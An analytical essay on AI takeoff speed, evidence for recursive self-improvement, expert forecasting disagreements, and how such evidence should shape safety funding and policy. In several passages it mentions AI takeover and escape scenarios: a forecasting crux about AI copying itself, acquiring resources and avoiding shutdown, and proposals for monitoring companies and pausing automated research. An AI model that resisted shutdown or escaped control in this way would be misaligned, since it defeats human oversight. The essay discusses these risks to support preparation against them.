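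Capability can rise quickly because AI is improving AI, or because companies are spending more on chips and researchers. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a way to tell these apart. He calculates a "recursive reproduction number" that does the same job as *k* in Yudkowsky's reactor:

reproduction number = recursive gain × operational closure ÷ frontier hardening

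Recursive gain is how much a small improvement in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later AI research. Operational closure is the share of that gain that reaches the next model after testing, review and training. Frontier hardening is how much the same improvement lowers the productivity of further work by using up the easier ideas.

Suppose one step up in ability could make later research 10% more productive, but 40% of that gain is lost because people can't review all of the AI's work, leaving a 6% gain (a closure of 60%). If the step also makes further progress 4% harder, the reproduction number is 6/4, or 1.5, so the effects of each improvement grow from one generation of models to the next. If closure were 30%, the number would be 0.75 and the effects would fade, even though the models were equally capable.

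In Burtsev's basic model, the reproduction number doesn't depend on the speed of research, so a company that doubled its effective research effort would progress faster without changing its reproduction number. A well-funded company could therefore progress rapidly with no self-amplifying feedback, while a slower one could already have passed the threshold. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification.

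The threshold is also hard to detect, because a laboratory that had just crossed it would look much like one that was merely doing well. Suppose an improvement takes half a year to lead to better research. With a reproduction number of 1.1, the extra progress from one small improvement could double at most once every 3.6 years, however much the company spent. With a reproduction number of 1.5, it could double about every 10 months.

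Burtsev ran his model with different strengths of recursive gain. He set the version without feedback to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, which is roughly what recent surveys of experts suggest, and placed artificial superintelligence (ASI) much further up the same scale:

| Recursive gain | Years until AGI | Further years until ASI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 (never self-amplifying) | 21.4 | 52.8 |
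| 3 (briefly and weakly self-amplifying) | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the values to show different kinds of behaviour, so the results are not forecasts. They show that feedback can have a large effect without ever becoming self-amplifying. In the second row, AGI arrives less than three years early, but ASI arrives about 22 years early. In the last row, the reproduction number falls sharply near the end because his model assumes a limit to what one research approach can achieve. A new approach could move that limit and start another burst.

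Measuring one company at a time could also mislead. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gets another 0.4 from the other's published ideas, tools and former employees. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, so improvements amplify across the pair, even though they would die out within either company alone.

Burtsev's threshold is closely related to the one in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and has the same practical weakness, since he says that the gain, the closure and the hardening can't be separately identified from existing data. The separation between speed and feedback is also partly an assumption, because he accepts that more compute could raise closure or shorten the development cycle. The framework can't show whether AI research is self-amplifying today, but it specifies which quantities to measure. Burtsev thinks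 the most informative sign would be that each gain in AI's research ability became more effective at producing the next one.

At Anthropic, for example, researchers would need to know whether the newest model added more to research than the previous one did. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold faster pace doesn't show this.

### Two camps look for a crux

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a near-total collapse lasting at least a million years. Participants from both sides spent weeks searching for observations that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

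The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, debated online and held one-to-one video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

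| Median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Even this small convergence came only partly from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said the reason was how governments and the public were responding to AI risk just after GPT-4's release.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result either, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. It is fairly normal for people to keep their views after working with opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had done so reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and most of the others said it was complicated.

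The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on 33, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. It was useful to both camps, because the sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments and wanted to see a demonstration, while the concerned participants would have been reassured by several more years of progress without such abilities.

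But even this question would close only about 5% of the gap, reducing the expected difference between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Questions about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities would close even less, which fits their weak positions in the table of predictions.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a good question for a sceptic who starts at 1% as one where a yes would raise her estimate to about 3.4%. That is a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, which would take someone else from 30% to 60%. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, but it moves the sceptic by only about 2.4 percentage points and the other person by 30. Someone at 0.1% also can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, because the average of her possible future estimates has to equal her present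 one.

Participants may also have imagined different events when they read the same question, so what looks like a shared crux may not be one. For example, given a question about an AI resisting shutdown, a concerned participant may picture a system defying governments, while a sceptic may picture an incident that only technically fits the wording.

The 5% figure applies to one question, and Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask what people would think if several surprising things happened together. The figure also concerns catastrophe, which depends on much more than takeoff speed, including whether AI systems develop dangerous goals and how society responds. A question that did badly as a test of views on catastrophe could still be a good test of takeoff speed.

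Two other answers bear more directly on takeoff. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned participants. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450.

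### What AI researchers expect

Researchers who work on AI also agree about the early stages and disagree about what comes later. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 researchers at leading AI companies, universities, other firms and nonprofits. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

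Seventeen people described a similar path, in which AI gets very good at coding, then handles parts of research, and finally runs whole research cycles by itself. Their predictions diverged after that point. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

Early milestones are less informative than they seem. Four participants wanted to track progress by the length of task AI could handle, from the one or two hours typical at the time to research projects of 40 hours or more. By November 2026, METR's time horizons had reportedly reached about a working week. People who expect AI research to speed up enormously and people who expect it to run into bottlenecks could both have predicted this much progress.

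Company researchers see unreleased models first, so the difference between their views and those of academics could reflect what they have seen. It could also arise because people who expect explosive growth are more likely to join those companies, or because staff have financial reasons to believe in their employer's product. The sample can't separate these explanations. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom they found through personal contacts and recommendations. They had also searched for people who had published on self-improving AI.

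The interviews are more useful as a warning that the evidence may not appear in public models. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to reserve models that could do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. The most common reasons for expecting internal use were that a release would help competitors and that serving customers would use up chips needed for research. Some participants disagreed because companies need revenue and have to satisfy investors. If the first group is right, tests of public models will become less informative as takeoff gets closer.

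### Forecasts that were too low

The accuracy of past forecasts is another kind of evidence. In a larger tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters predicted that AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. Field and colleagues note that an OpenAI model did so in 2025.

You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an online reference entry, reports secondhand that superforecasters in the tournament had assigned a probability of only 9.7% to AI benchmark results that later occurred. Likelihood ratios can compare forecasters as well as theories. If another forecaster had given those results a 50% chance, the outcome would favour that person's view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by a factor of about five.

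This should probably shift opinion about takeoff only a little. Both panels expected AI to reach a particular level later than it did. That is a mistake about timelines and, like Good's missed date of 1978, is very weak evidence about how fast progress will be afterwards. The misses are a better reason to distrust the panels' long timelines, and to doubt anyone who says that a given ability is decades away.

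Experts' timelines to AGI have stayed fairly long. Burtsev cites a later wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the institute's regular survey, in which 205 experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. The middle half of the distribution ran from 2039 to 2065. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI authors, using a different definition, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2047. These forecasts don't show whether the next step after AGI would take months or decades.

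Detailed scenarios are easier to grade than surveys, but they have the same problem. *AI 2027* puts its most extreme acceleration in 2027, so comparing it with events in 2025 and 2026 mostly tests its view of ordinary progress. If it has been accurate so far, people should take its dates more seriously, but its account of an intelligence explosion would still be almost untested.

### Whether the dispute is philosophical

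If eight weeks of debate and 33 forecasting questions hardly changed anyone's mind, perhaps the disagreement isn't about evidence at all. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue something close to this. They divide the debate between "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and "skeptics", and think that three questions separate them:

1. Can a machine be intelligent, and could we tell?
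2. How much history should people use when they predict technology, and how far ahead can they predict?
3. Will innovations keep outpacing the bottlenecks that hold them back?

Fisher and Severini describe three possible worlds in answer to the third question. If bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, technology stagnates. If the two keep pace, growth is steady. If innovations grow faster, progress is self-reinforcing. They think the answers to all three questions are "not liable to scientific proof".

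Observations can do little to settle some versions of the debate. In 1983, the science fiction author Vernor Vinge argued that people could be more certain of a coming technological singularity than of how it would happen. Hardly any observation can count against a claim that something will happen eventually, by whatever route, so likelihood ratios don't help to test it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's project also gives them some support. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. More data about AI can't easily show which starting point is right.

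People can test more predictions about technological growth than Fisher and Severini suggest, as two of their own examples show. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams predicted that technological progress would approach an infinite rate by 2025. In 2005, the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use in America and expected it to level off at about 72%. Internet use was around 92% and still rising when Fisher and Severini wrote. Adams's extrapolation was far too fast and Modis's was too slow, and both errors were easy to see.

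Their first question matters much less for takeoff than for philosophy. A laboratory can count the working improvements an AI system produces without deciding whether the system understands anything. Their second question is partly a matter of judgement, but people who choose different periods of history usually make different predictions, and some of these can be checked within a few years.

The third question, whether innovations outpace bottlenecks, is the easiest to measure, at least for AI software. It is roughly the question of whether r stays above 1 when the stock of chips is fixed. Present estimates are poor because companies publish little and nobody has run the right experiments. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would be well worth having, so requiring scientific proof sets the standard too high.

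The Second Thoughts essay *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* argues that debates about AI that look like clashes of values often rest on unstated assumptions about facts. In 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen guessed that advanced AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual American growth. Around the same time, Paul Christiano gave a 15% chance that by 2030 there would be AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a swarm of solar panels that would capture the sun's entire output. People whose forecasts differ that much will probably want different policies, even if they share the same values.

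The part of the dispute that compares AI with the whole of human history is largely philosophical and will probably stay that way. Whether AI research can accelerate without more chips is an ordinary empirical question, but few people have been in a position to study it.

### Tests worth running

Ho and Whitfill's proposed trial of randomly chosen compute budgets could help tell the rival views apart. Their estimate of compute's share implies that researchers with a tenth of their usual compute would work about 78% more slowly, while the guess made for *AI 2027* implies a slowdown of only about 40%.

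Suppose a trial finds a slowdown of 50%, with a typical error of 15 percentage points. Assuming the errors follow a bell curve, this result is about 4.6 times as likely if the true figure is 40% as if it is 78%. If 40% stood for a fast takeoff and 78% for a slow one, the result would raise a 30% chance of a fast takeoff to about 66%. With a typical error of 30 points, the result would be only about 1.5 times as likely, and the 30% would rise to just 39%. A small, noisy trial might therefore be a waste of money.

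The real ratio would be lower in both cases. Takeoff could be slow for reasons unrelated to compute, such as tasks that AI can't do or a lack of data. The trial would also test a tenfold cut in compute, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour by thousands.

A different part of the question is whether small experiments predict large ones. Suppose a company used small training runs to pick the best five of 20 ideas. Guessing would usually find one or two of the five that do best at full size, so the small runs would need to find four or five to suggest that researchers can manage without many large experiments. Researchers who can't afford full-sized runs could compare tiny runs with medium ones to see whether their rankings agree less as the difference in size grows. This would be weaker evidence, because the rankings might diverge only at the largest scale.

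Companies could also provide evidence by reporting how they divide their research spending. The figures would be evidence for a fast takeoff if each improvement needed fewer and smaller experiments as AI took over more of the work, and for a slow one if spending on experiments kept rising for the same amount of progress.

Burtsev's framework suggests also measuring how much of the AI's research work ends up in the next model and how long that takes. Outsiders can't work these out from public releases, and if companies keep their best research models to themselves, reporting may be the only way to learn the figures. Almost all of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favoured transparency-based measures, but they were split on whether governments should set red lines.

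Before any of these tests is run, people on each side should write down how likely they think each result is, so that it is harder to claim afterwards that they had expected the outcome all along. If both sides gave nearly the same probabilities, the test would not help settle the dispute about takeoff, and the money would be better spent on another test.

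## How evidence should move money and people

A funder needs to know how likely each takeoff scenario is and how much good extra work would do in it. Greater confidence in a fast takeoff therefore does not by itself justify spending more on preparing for one. If takeoff were certain to start next week and finish within a month, a grant for a five-year research programme would achieve nothing.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses "leverage" for the value of the next unit of work if a given scenario occurs. Multiplying leverage by the scenario's probability gives the work's expected value. Suppose another million dollars spent on work designed for a fast takeoff would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points if takeoff is fast, and the same amount spent on work designed for a slow takeoff would cut it by 0.01 points if takeoff is slow. With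 a 30% chance of a fast takeoff, the expected reduction is 0.006 points for the fast-takeoff work and 0.007 for the slow-takeoff work. If new evidence raises that chance to 46%, the figures become 0.0092 and 0.0054, and the next million should go to the fast-takeoff work instead.

### Leverage on different timelines

People often argue that work on AI risk has the most leverage if AI arrives soon, because few others are preparing for that and AI systems would be more likely to seize control from people. In what it calls a rough research note, Forethought agrees with both points but finds considerations on the other side. It compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

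Timelines and takeoff speeds are separate questions, but Forethought expects later timelines to mean slower takeoffs. This is partly because AI would both arrive later and take off more slowly if each improvement were hard to find. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* gives a reason for the opposite link. For a given difficulty of building human-level AI, a slower takeoff brings it sooner, because earlier systems do more to speed up research. So learning that AI will arrive late should only slightly change a person's view of takeoff speed.

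Forethought also separates two ways to do good. Reducing the risk of an AI takeover is worth the reduction multiplied by the value of the future people get if they avoid one. Improving that future, for instance by preventing a coup that relies on AI, is worth the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30 to 50% more valuable if full automation came in 2035 than if it came in 2027. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would therefore have to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline to do as much good. Forethought finds it plausible that researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately would manage this. Funders probably wouldn't, because new projects need time to train staff before they can use large sums well. A slower takeoff might also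 give funders a long period in which to pay for human-level AI researchers. Work on improving the future probably has the most leverage if automation is more than ten years away.

These estimates depend heavily on political judgements. Forethought marks down the 2045 scenario mainly because it expects authoritarian governments such as China's to have more influence by then, and the 2027 scenario mainly because of the risk that a few people gain extreme power. Someone who weighed these dangers differently could easily reverse the ranking. The advice to researchers and funders is more robust, because funders can save money until 2035 while researchers can't save their working time.

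Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) recommends planning for a wide range of dates when transformative AI might arrive. One example from discussion of the essay is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting it soon. His estimates imply a 28% chance that it arrives during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later, so a plan that suits only one of those terms would probably be wasted.

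One commenter replied that most people should still concentrate on short timelines, giving a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. The commenter argued that work for short timelines usually remains useful if AI comes later, while work for long timelines is less often useful if AI comes sooner. In an interview with Wiblin, Ord agreed that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but he still favoured a balanced portfolio.

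### Splitting a budget

A simple formula shows how far the balance should shift. Suppose a funder spends a share x of her budget on work that helps only if takeoff is fast, and the rest on work that helps only if it is slow. The chance of a fast takeoff is p. Returns are logarithmic, which means that each doubling of spending does the same amount of good, a for the first kind of work and b for the second. Apart from a constant, the expected good is

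p × a × log₂ x + (1 − p) × b × log₂(1 − x)

At the best split, moving a dollar from one kind of work to the other makes no difference:

pa ÷ x = (1 − p)b ÷ (1 − x)

Solving for x gives

x = pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b)

If a is twice b and p is 30%, the share for fast-takeoff work is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.7), or 46%. A result with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise p to 46% and the share to 63%. The ratio of fast-takeoff to slow-takeoff spending would double from 6:7 to 12:7, just as the odds would double. If a result the funder was waiting for failed to appear and p fell to 12.5%, the share would fall to 22%.

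One reason to expect roughly logarithmic returns is that nobody knows how hard the problem is (Cotton-Barratt 2015, *Allocating risk mitigation across time*). Suppose that making AI safe could take anywhere from 10 to 10 million researcher-years, and that the true figure is equally likely to fall in each of the six tenfold steps in that range. Going from 10 researcher-years to 100 then raises the chance of success by one in six, and so does going from 1 million to 10 million. An extra researcher therefore matters far more in a small field than in a large one.

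The formula is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. It fails most obviously when the same work helps in both scenarios. Suppose there are no diminishing returns, and a dollar spent on work specialised for one scenario does one unit of good in that scenario and none in the other. A dollar spent on general work, such as better reporting of AI incidents, does 0.8 units in either. General work is then the best choice whenever the probability of a fast takeoff is between 20% and 80%, so a change in that probability from 30% to 46% should not change the budget.

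How a funder should split her money also depends on what other funders spend. Suppose she controls $10 million of a total of $100 million, and the others have already put $60 million into fast-takeoff work and $30 million into slow-takeoff work. With p at 30%, the ideal total for fast-takeoff work is $46 million, so she should give everything to slow-takeoff work. With p at 46%, the ideal total is $63 million, so she should give $3 million to fast-takeoff work and $7 million to slow-takeoff work, even though she now thinks fast-takeoff work should get most of the money overall.

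The formula also assumes that money has its effect as soon as the funder spends it. Forethought mentions recruiting school pupils and supporting candidates for junior political offices as work that takes many years to produce results. A funder who becomes convinced of a fast takeoff in 2028 can't turn a half-finished programme of this kind into technical research.

Evidence can change leverage as well as probability. Suppose the result that raised p from 30% to 46% also showed that a fast takeoff would leave much less time for useful work, so that a fell from twice b to equal b. The best share would stay at 46%. People who argue that a finding makes fast takeoff more likely, and then go straight to a conclusion about budgets, have not checked whether the finding also changes leverage.

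### Early work and late work

Ord's earlier essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Global Priorities Project, 2014), asks when each kind of work does the most good. His main reason for waiting is that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what would help against it, a problem he calls nearsightedness. Someone might spend a decade making one kind of AI safer, then discover that developers had moved on to another kind or would have solved the problem anyway.

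He also gives four reasons to work early:

- Course setting: a movement heading in the wrong direction loses less if it turns round sooner.
- Self-improvement: skills and efficient organisations pay off for longer when people acquire them early.
- Growth: one hour spent recruiting others might produce a hundred hours of work later.
- Serial depth: some research has to happen in sequence, like the storeys of a skyscraper, and adding people at the end can't replace the missing years.

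Ord concluded that people should first build up money, influence and numbers, then do most of the specific research in later decades. He thought it plausible that specific research done immediately would have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction could have ten times as much, though both factors of ten are guesses.

Which work is most useful now depends on how far away the danger is. Ord used a survey in which experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, or 2050 among the leading researchers, and inferred that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. Chan and colleagues think policymakers should take seriously the possibility that AI research will be fully automated within a few years. If that might happen, Ord's argument favours much more specific research now, because people can already study systems that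 resemble the ones they are worried about, and a student who starts a degree to prepare for 2028 may finish too late.

A commenter on Ord's essay added that actual research is better at attracting researchers than talk about research, which mostly attracts people who like talking about it. Ord partly allows for this, accepting that some early research may be necessary for credibility, fundraising and finding out which problems matter.

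Cotton-Barratt starts from a different asymmetry. Many people will have a chance to work on AI that arrives in fifty years, but only people working today can prepare for AI that arrives soon. He defines "soon" as within 20 years of 2015 and "later" as the following 50 years. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford gave him rough estimates of four ratios:

| Ratio | Median | Range |
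|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI comes soon, divided by chance that it comes later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Usefulness of today's work for the soon case, divided by its usefulness for the later case | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| All the work the later case will ever get, divided by all the work for the soon case | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work already done for the later case, divided by work already done for the soon case | 3 | 1 to 10 |

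In his first model, today's work has no effect on how much other people do later. Multiplying the first three medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3, so work on the soon case is about three times as valuable. In his second model, early work attracts more work, and a 1% increase now means 1% more in every later year. The value of additional work then depends on how much already exists, and the calculation becomes 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on the later case is about 1.5 times as valuable.

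Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions and thinks the truth lies between them. The result depends as much on the estimates as on the choice of model. The first model gives 0.12 with everyone's lowest figures and about 150 with everyone's highest. He concludes that neither kind of work is likely to be worth vastly more than the other, so an unusually good project of either kind can beat a typical project of the other.

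Evidence about timelines could bring the results of the two models into line. If AI comes in one of the two periods, a ratio of 0.22 means an 18% chance that it comes in the first. If that chance rose above 25%, with the other medians unchanged, the soon case would come out ahead in the second model too. Many people have probably raised their estimates by that much since 2015. But the field has also grown, so the other ratios may no longer hold.

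### How fast to spend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money donors have set aside for AI risk. Each year she can pay for research into safe AI, pay for influence over how companies develop AI, or save. A computer then searches for the spending plan that gives the best chance of AGI going well.

Preparation and success follow an S-shaped curve in their model. A little preparation barely improves the odds, the middle stretch improves them a lot, and beyond that more money adds little. The table gives the average share of capital that the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030:

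| How hard success is | AGI expected around 2030 | Around 2040 | Around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5 to 6.5% |

If success is hard and AGI is near, the funder should spend heavily to reach, before AGI arrives, the point where additional spending most improves the odds of success. If success is equally hard but AGI is far away, she should save until she can afford a serious attempt. A finding that alignment is harder than expected could therefore justify either faster or slower spending, depending on the timeline.

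The results also depend on about 40 inputs. These are Cook's best guesses, and he says he spent as little as five minutes on some of them. He assumed that donors' wealth was growing by 20% a year and that this growth would slow to 8.5%. More than half of his figure for total wealth, $17 billion, belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose companies went bankrupt the following month. In the model, a poorer funder saves more, so losing that money should have lowered the recommended spending rate. The model also largely leaves out research funded by others, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness.

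*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents a rival model in which the recommended spending rate is no more than 5% a year, even with an aggressive timeline. Its author thinks the model supports faster spending when timelines are short, but says that the model is not correct. Together, the two models are better evidence for spending faster when timelines are short than for any particular rate.

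Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors linked to effective altruism were spending at most 3% of their capital for AI risk each year. Open Philanthropy had given about $157 million to AI work by then, out of roughly $1.5 billion in total grants. Those figures are four years old and don't cover governments or companies. More recently, Raj put safety's share of Anthropic's research compute at about 6%, but that figure covers one week and doesn't show what would make the company change the share.

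Even a large increase in donations would be small next to commercial spending. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that leading AI companies are using more capital, as a share of American output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Donations therefore probably achieve the most where companies have little reason to pay, such as for independent tests of the companies' own claims.

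What a funder invests her savings in can matter as much as the rate at which she saves. Forethought notes that shares in today's leading AI companies would be most valuable if AI arrives soon, whereas on longer timelines those companies might lose their lead or their valuations might crash. A funder holding these shares would therefore have more money in the scenarios where she has the least time to spend it.

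### What to fund

Chan and colleagues recommend three priorities to policymakers. The first is to find out what is happening inside AI companies. Companies would report in a standard form on what limits their progress, how much research AI does, how fast software is improving, and what goes wrong when they use AI systems internally. Independent auditors or officials might also work inside some companies, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear power stations.

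Chan and colleagues' second priority is to develop ways to slow or redirect an intelligence explosion. Governments could require safety measures before allowing further development, or limit how far capabilities may rise within a given period. They could require companies to test automated researchers on isolated networks, and prepare with data centre operators to pause particular research jobs. Governments would also need ways to check that other countries were keeping to any agreement. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except one it favours.

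The third priority is to help society adapt, with emergency plans, better medical defences against engineered diseases and legal limits on how governments use AI. AI may speed up some dangers more than the defences against them. It could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus would spread by itself, while people would still have to make and administer the vaccine.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue for working on many challenges at once, rather than solving only alignment and leaving the rest to aligned AI. Some dangers could arrive before an aligned superintelligence does, and others have solutions that people can only put in place beforehand, such as agreements to share power.

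One thought experiment shows how fast change strains institutions by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that if the administration had been forced to decide within a day, it would have taken a much riskier course.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest six kinds of preparation:

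1. Prevent any small group from gaining too much power, for instance by spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries.
2. Make it more likely that the people who control advanced AI are responsible and accountable.
3. Build AI tools that help groups reason, negotiate and decide.
4. Remove rules that needlessly stop governments using advanced AI.
5. Start designing institutions for new questions, such as the rights of digital beings and property claims in space.
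6. Help more people understand what an intelligence explosion would involve.

The list is sensible but too broad to guide how money and people are allocated. Space law might matter enormously in the long run, but an extra year of preparing for it probably matters less than an extra year of work on who controls the first fully automated AI laboratory. The paper also distinguishes problems people can leave to later AI from problems they can't, and that distinction is more useful than the list for choosing between these items.

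Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, favour resilience, which means strengthening defences and institutions so that society can absorb harm from many sources. They oppose trying to keep powerful models in a few hands. Their position overlaps with the third priority of Chan and colleagues but conflicts with parts of the second. The conflict is partly about facts. If AI research accelerates sharply inside one company, institutions may not get enough experience to adapt. If acceleration fades, strict limits on development would have large downsides and prevent less harm.

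In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Vinding questions Lukas Gloor's argument that altruists could expect to do the most good by focusing on AI. Vinding accepts that AI poses serious risks, but he stresses the good that the same effort could do elsewhere. He wants more research into what people should prioritise, especially if they aim to reduce suffering.

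To show that better thinking might achieve little by itself, he imagines everyone waking up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. He adds that most machines already run at 15 to 40% of the greatest efficiency physics allows, so engineers can't double their efficiency more than a couple of times.

One reply, already in Gloor's essay, is that nobody knows how long the technical and political problems of AI safety will take to solve, so it makes sense to start early when the stakes are high enough. Vinding agrees with preparing for high-stakes outcomes, but wants a clearer idea of how likely they are. Another reply is that the limits on engines are weak evidence of limits on software, where developers have continued to find large gains. Vinding also doubted that learning by trial and error would bring machines much closer to the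 full range of human abilities. That doubt seems less justified now that similar training has made models much better at mathematics and programming.

His argument about opportunity cost still holds despite these replies. As more people move into AI work, each additional person adds less, and eventually the next person would do more good elsewhere. Evidence for a fast takeoff increases the number of people who should move into AI work, but that number still has a limit.

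### Matching findings to work

The tests that could distinguish between takeoff models would also favour different kinds of work. The pairings below are judgements:

| If researchers found that | The work that would gain most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiments reliably predict large ones | Technical alignment now | A shortage of chips would do less to delay a takeoff, leaving little time for research later |
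| Each new model adds more to AI research than the last | Monitoring inside companies | The acceleration could begin with models that no outsider has seen |
| Progress keeps needing more and larger experiments | Oversight of data centres, and agreements between states | Chips would limit the pace, and officials can count them more easily than ideas |
| AI's contribution levels off over several generations of models | Slower institutional work and training new people | Projects that take ten years would have time to pay off |
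| Safety methods that work on today's models fail on the next generation | Saving part of the budget | Work on later models would be worth more |

The last finding affects leverage, not takeoff speed, and acting on it alone would be dangerous. If the methods fail and takeoff is also fast, a funder who has saved her money may have only months to spend it. She could reduce that risk by paying now to train researchers and set up organisations that could expand quickly, while saving the money intended for large experiments.

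Monitoring has the strongest case for funding today, because its value depends least on which model is right. If takeoff is fast, monitoring may give the only warning. If it is slow, governments can learn from the same reports that they can avoid harsher rules. Monitoring also produces the evidence needed to choose between the other rows. But a regulator who learns that research is accelerating gains very little without the power to respond, so some work on Chan and colleagues' second priority has to happen at the same time.

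There is also a good case for putting money and people into alignment research, especially people who already have the skills. The case for giving it nearly all the available money is weaker, because a sudden increase in funding can't create experienced researchers.

### Waiting for evidence

Some tests would take years, so a funder has to decide whether to wait for them. Suppose she can fund only one of two projects. The first is worth 2 if takeoff is fast and nothing if it is slow. The second is worth 1 if takeoff is slow and nothing if it is fast. With a 30% chance of a fast takeoff, the first has an expected value of 0.6 and the second 0.7, so she would choose the second.

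Now suppose she can wait for a result that has an 80% chance of appearing if takeoff will be fast and a 40% chance if it will be slow. She will choose the first project if the result appears and the second if it doesn't. In 100 possible worlds, she correctly prepares for a fast takeoff in 24 and for a slow one in 42. Her average is (24 × 2 + 42 × 1) ÷ 100, or 0.9, which is nearly 30% better than choosing at once.

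The gain from waiting disappears if the delay makes the first project about 42% less valuable. A two-year trial could easily cause that loss if a fast takeoff might begin in three years. The trial would also have been useless for this choice if both projects had been worth the same, because a 46% chance of a fast takeoff would still have left the second project ahead. Before waiting for a result, a funder should check whether any possible outcome would change her decision.

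Cook and Corlouer include a favourable version of such evidence in their model, an "AGI fire alarm" from which the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive. If she gets six months' notice and can spend 10% of her money in that time, her expected success, measured as a discounted probability, rises by 36%. If she gets a year's notice and can spend 20%, it rises by 56%. The prospect of an alarm also makes it better to spend more beforehand.

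Real evidence is unlikely to be that clear, and institutions respond slowly even when it is. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a key American meeting about authorising a COVID vaccine, held almost a month after the trial results came out. The regulator's rules required at least 15 days' public notice.

Chan and colleagues suggest preparing policies in advance and activating them as evidence emerges, because legal and physical safeguards can take years to build. A government could pass a reporting law now, develop methods for verifying an agreement, and settle with data centres how they would pause a research job. It could put off the decision to pause anything until it saw, for example, two successive models that each added more to research than the one before. Donors could likewise announce which results would make them move money, and how much.

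Acting early has drawbacks if the evidence turns out to be misleading. Cotton-Barratt worried that if a large effort conveyed confidence that AI was coming soon and it didn't come, people would be less willing to listen when the danger was real. Governments could also find it hard to give up emergency powers. A modest change in the odds is enough to justify a reporting rule that a later parliament can repeal, but stopping development across an industry should require much stronger evidence.
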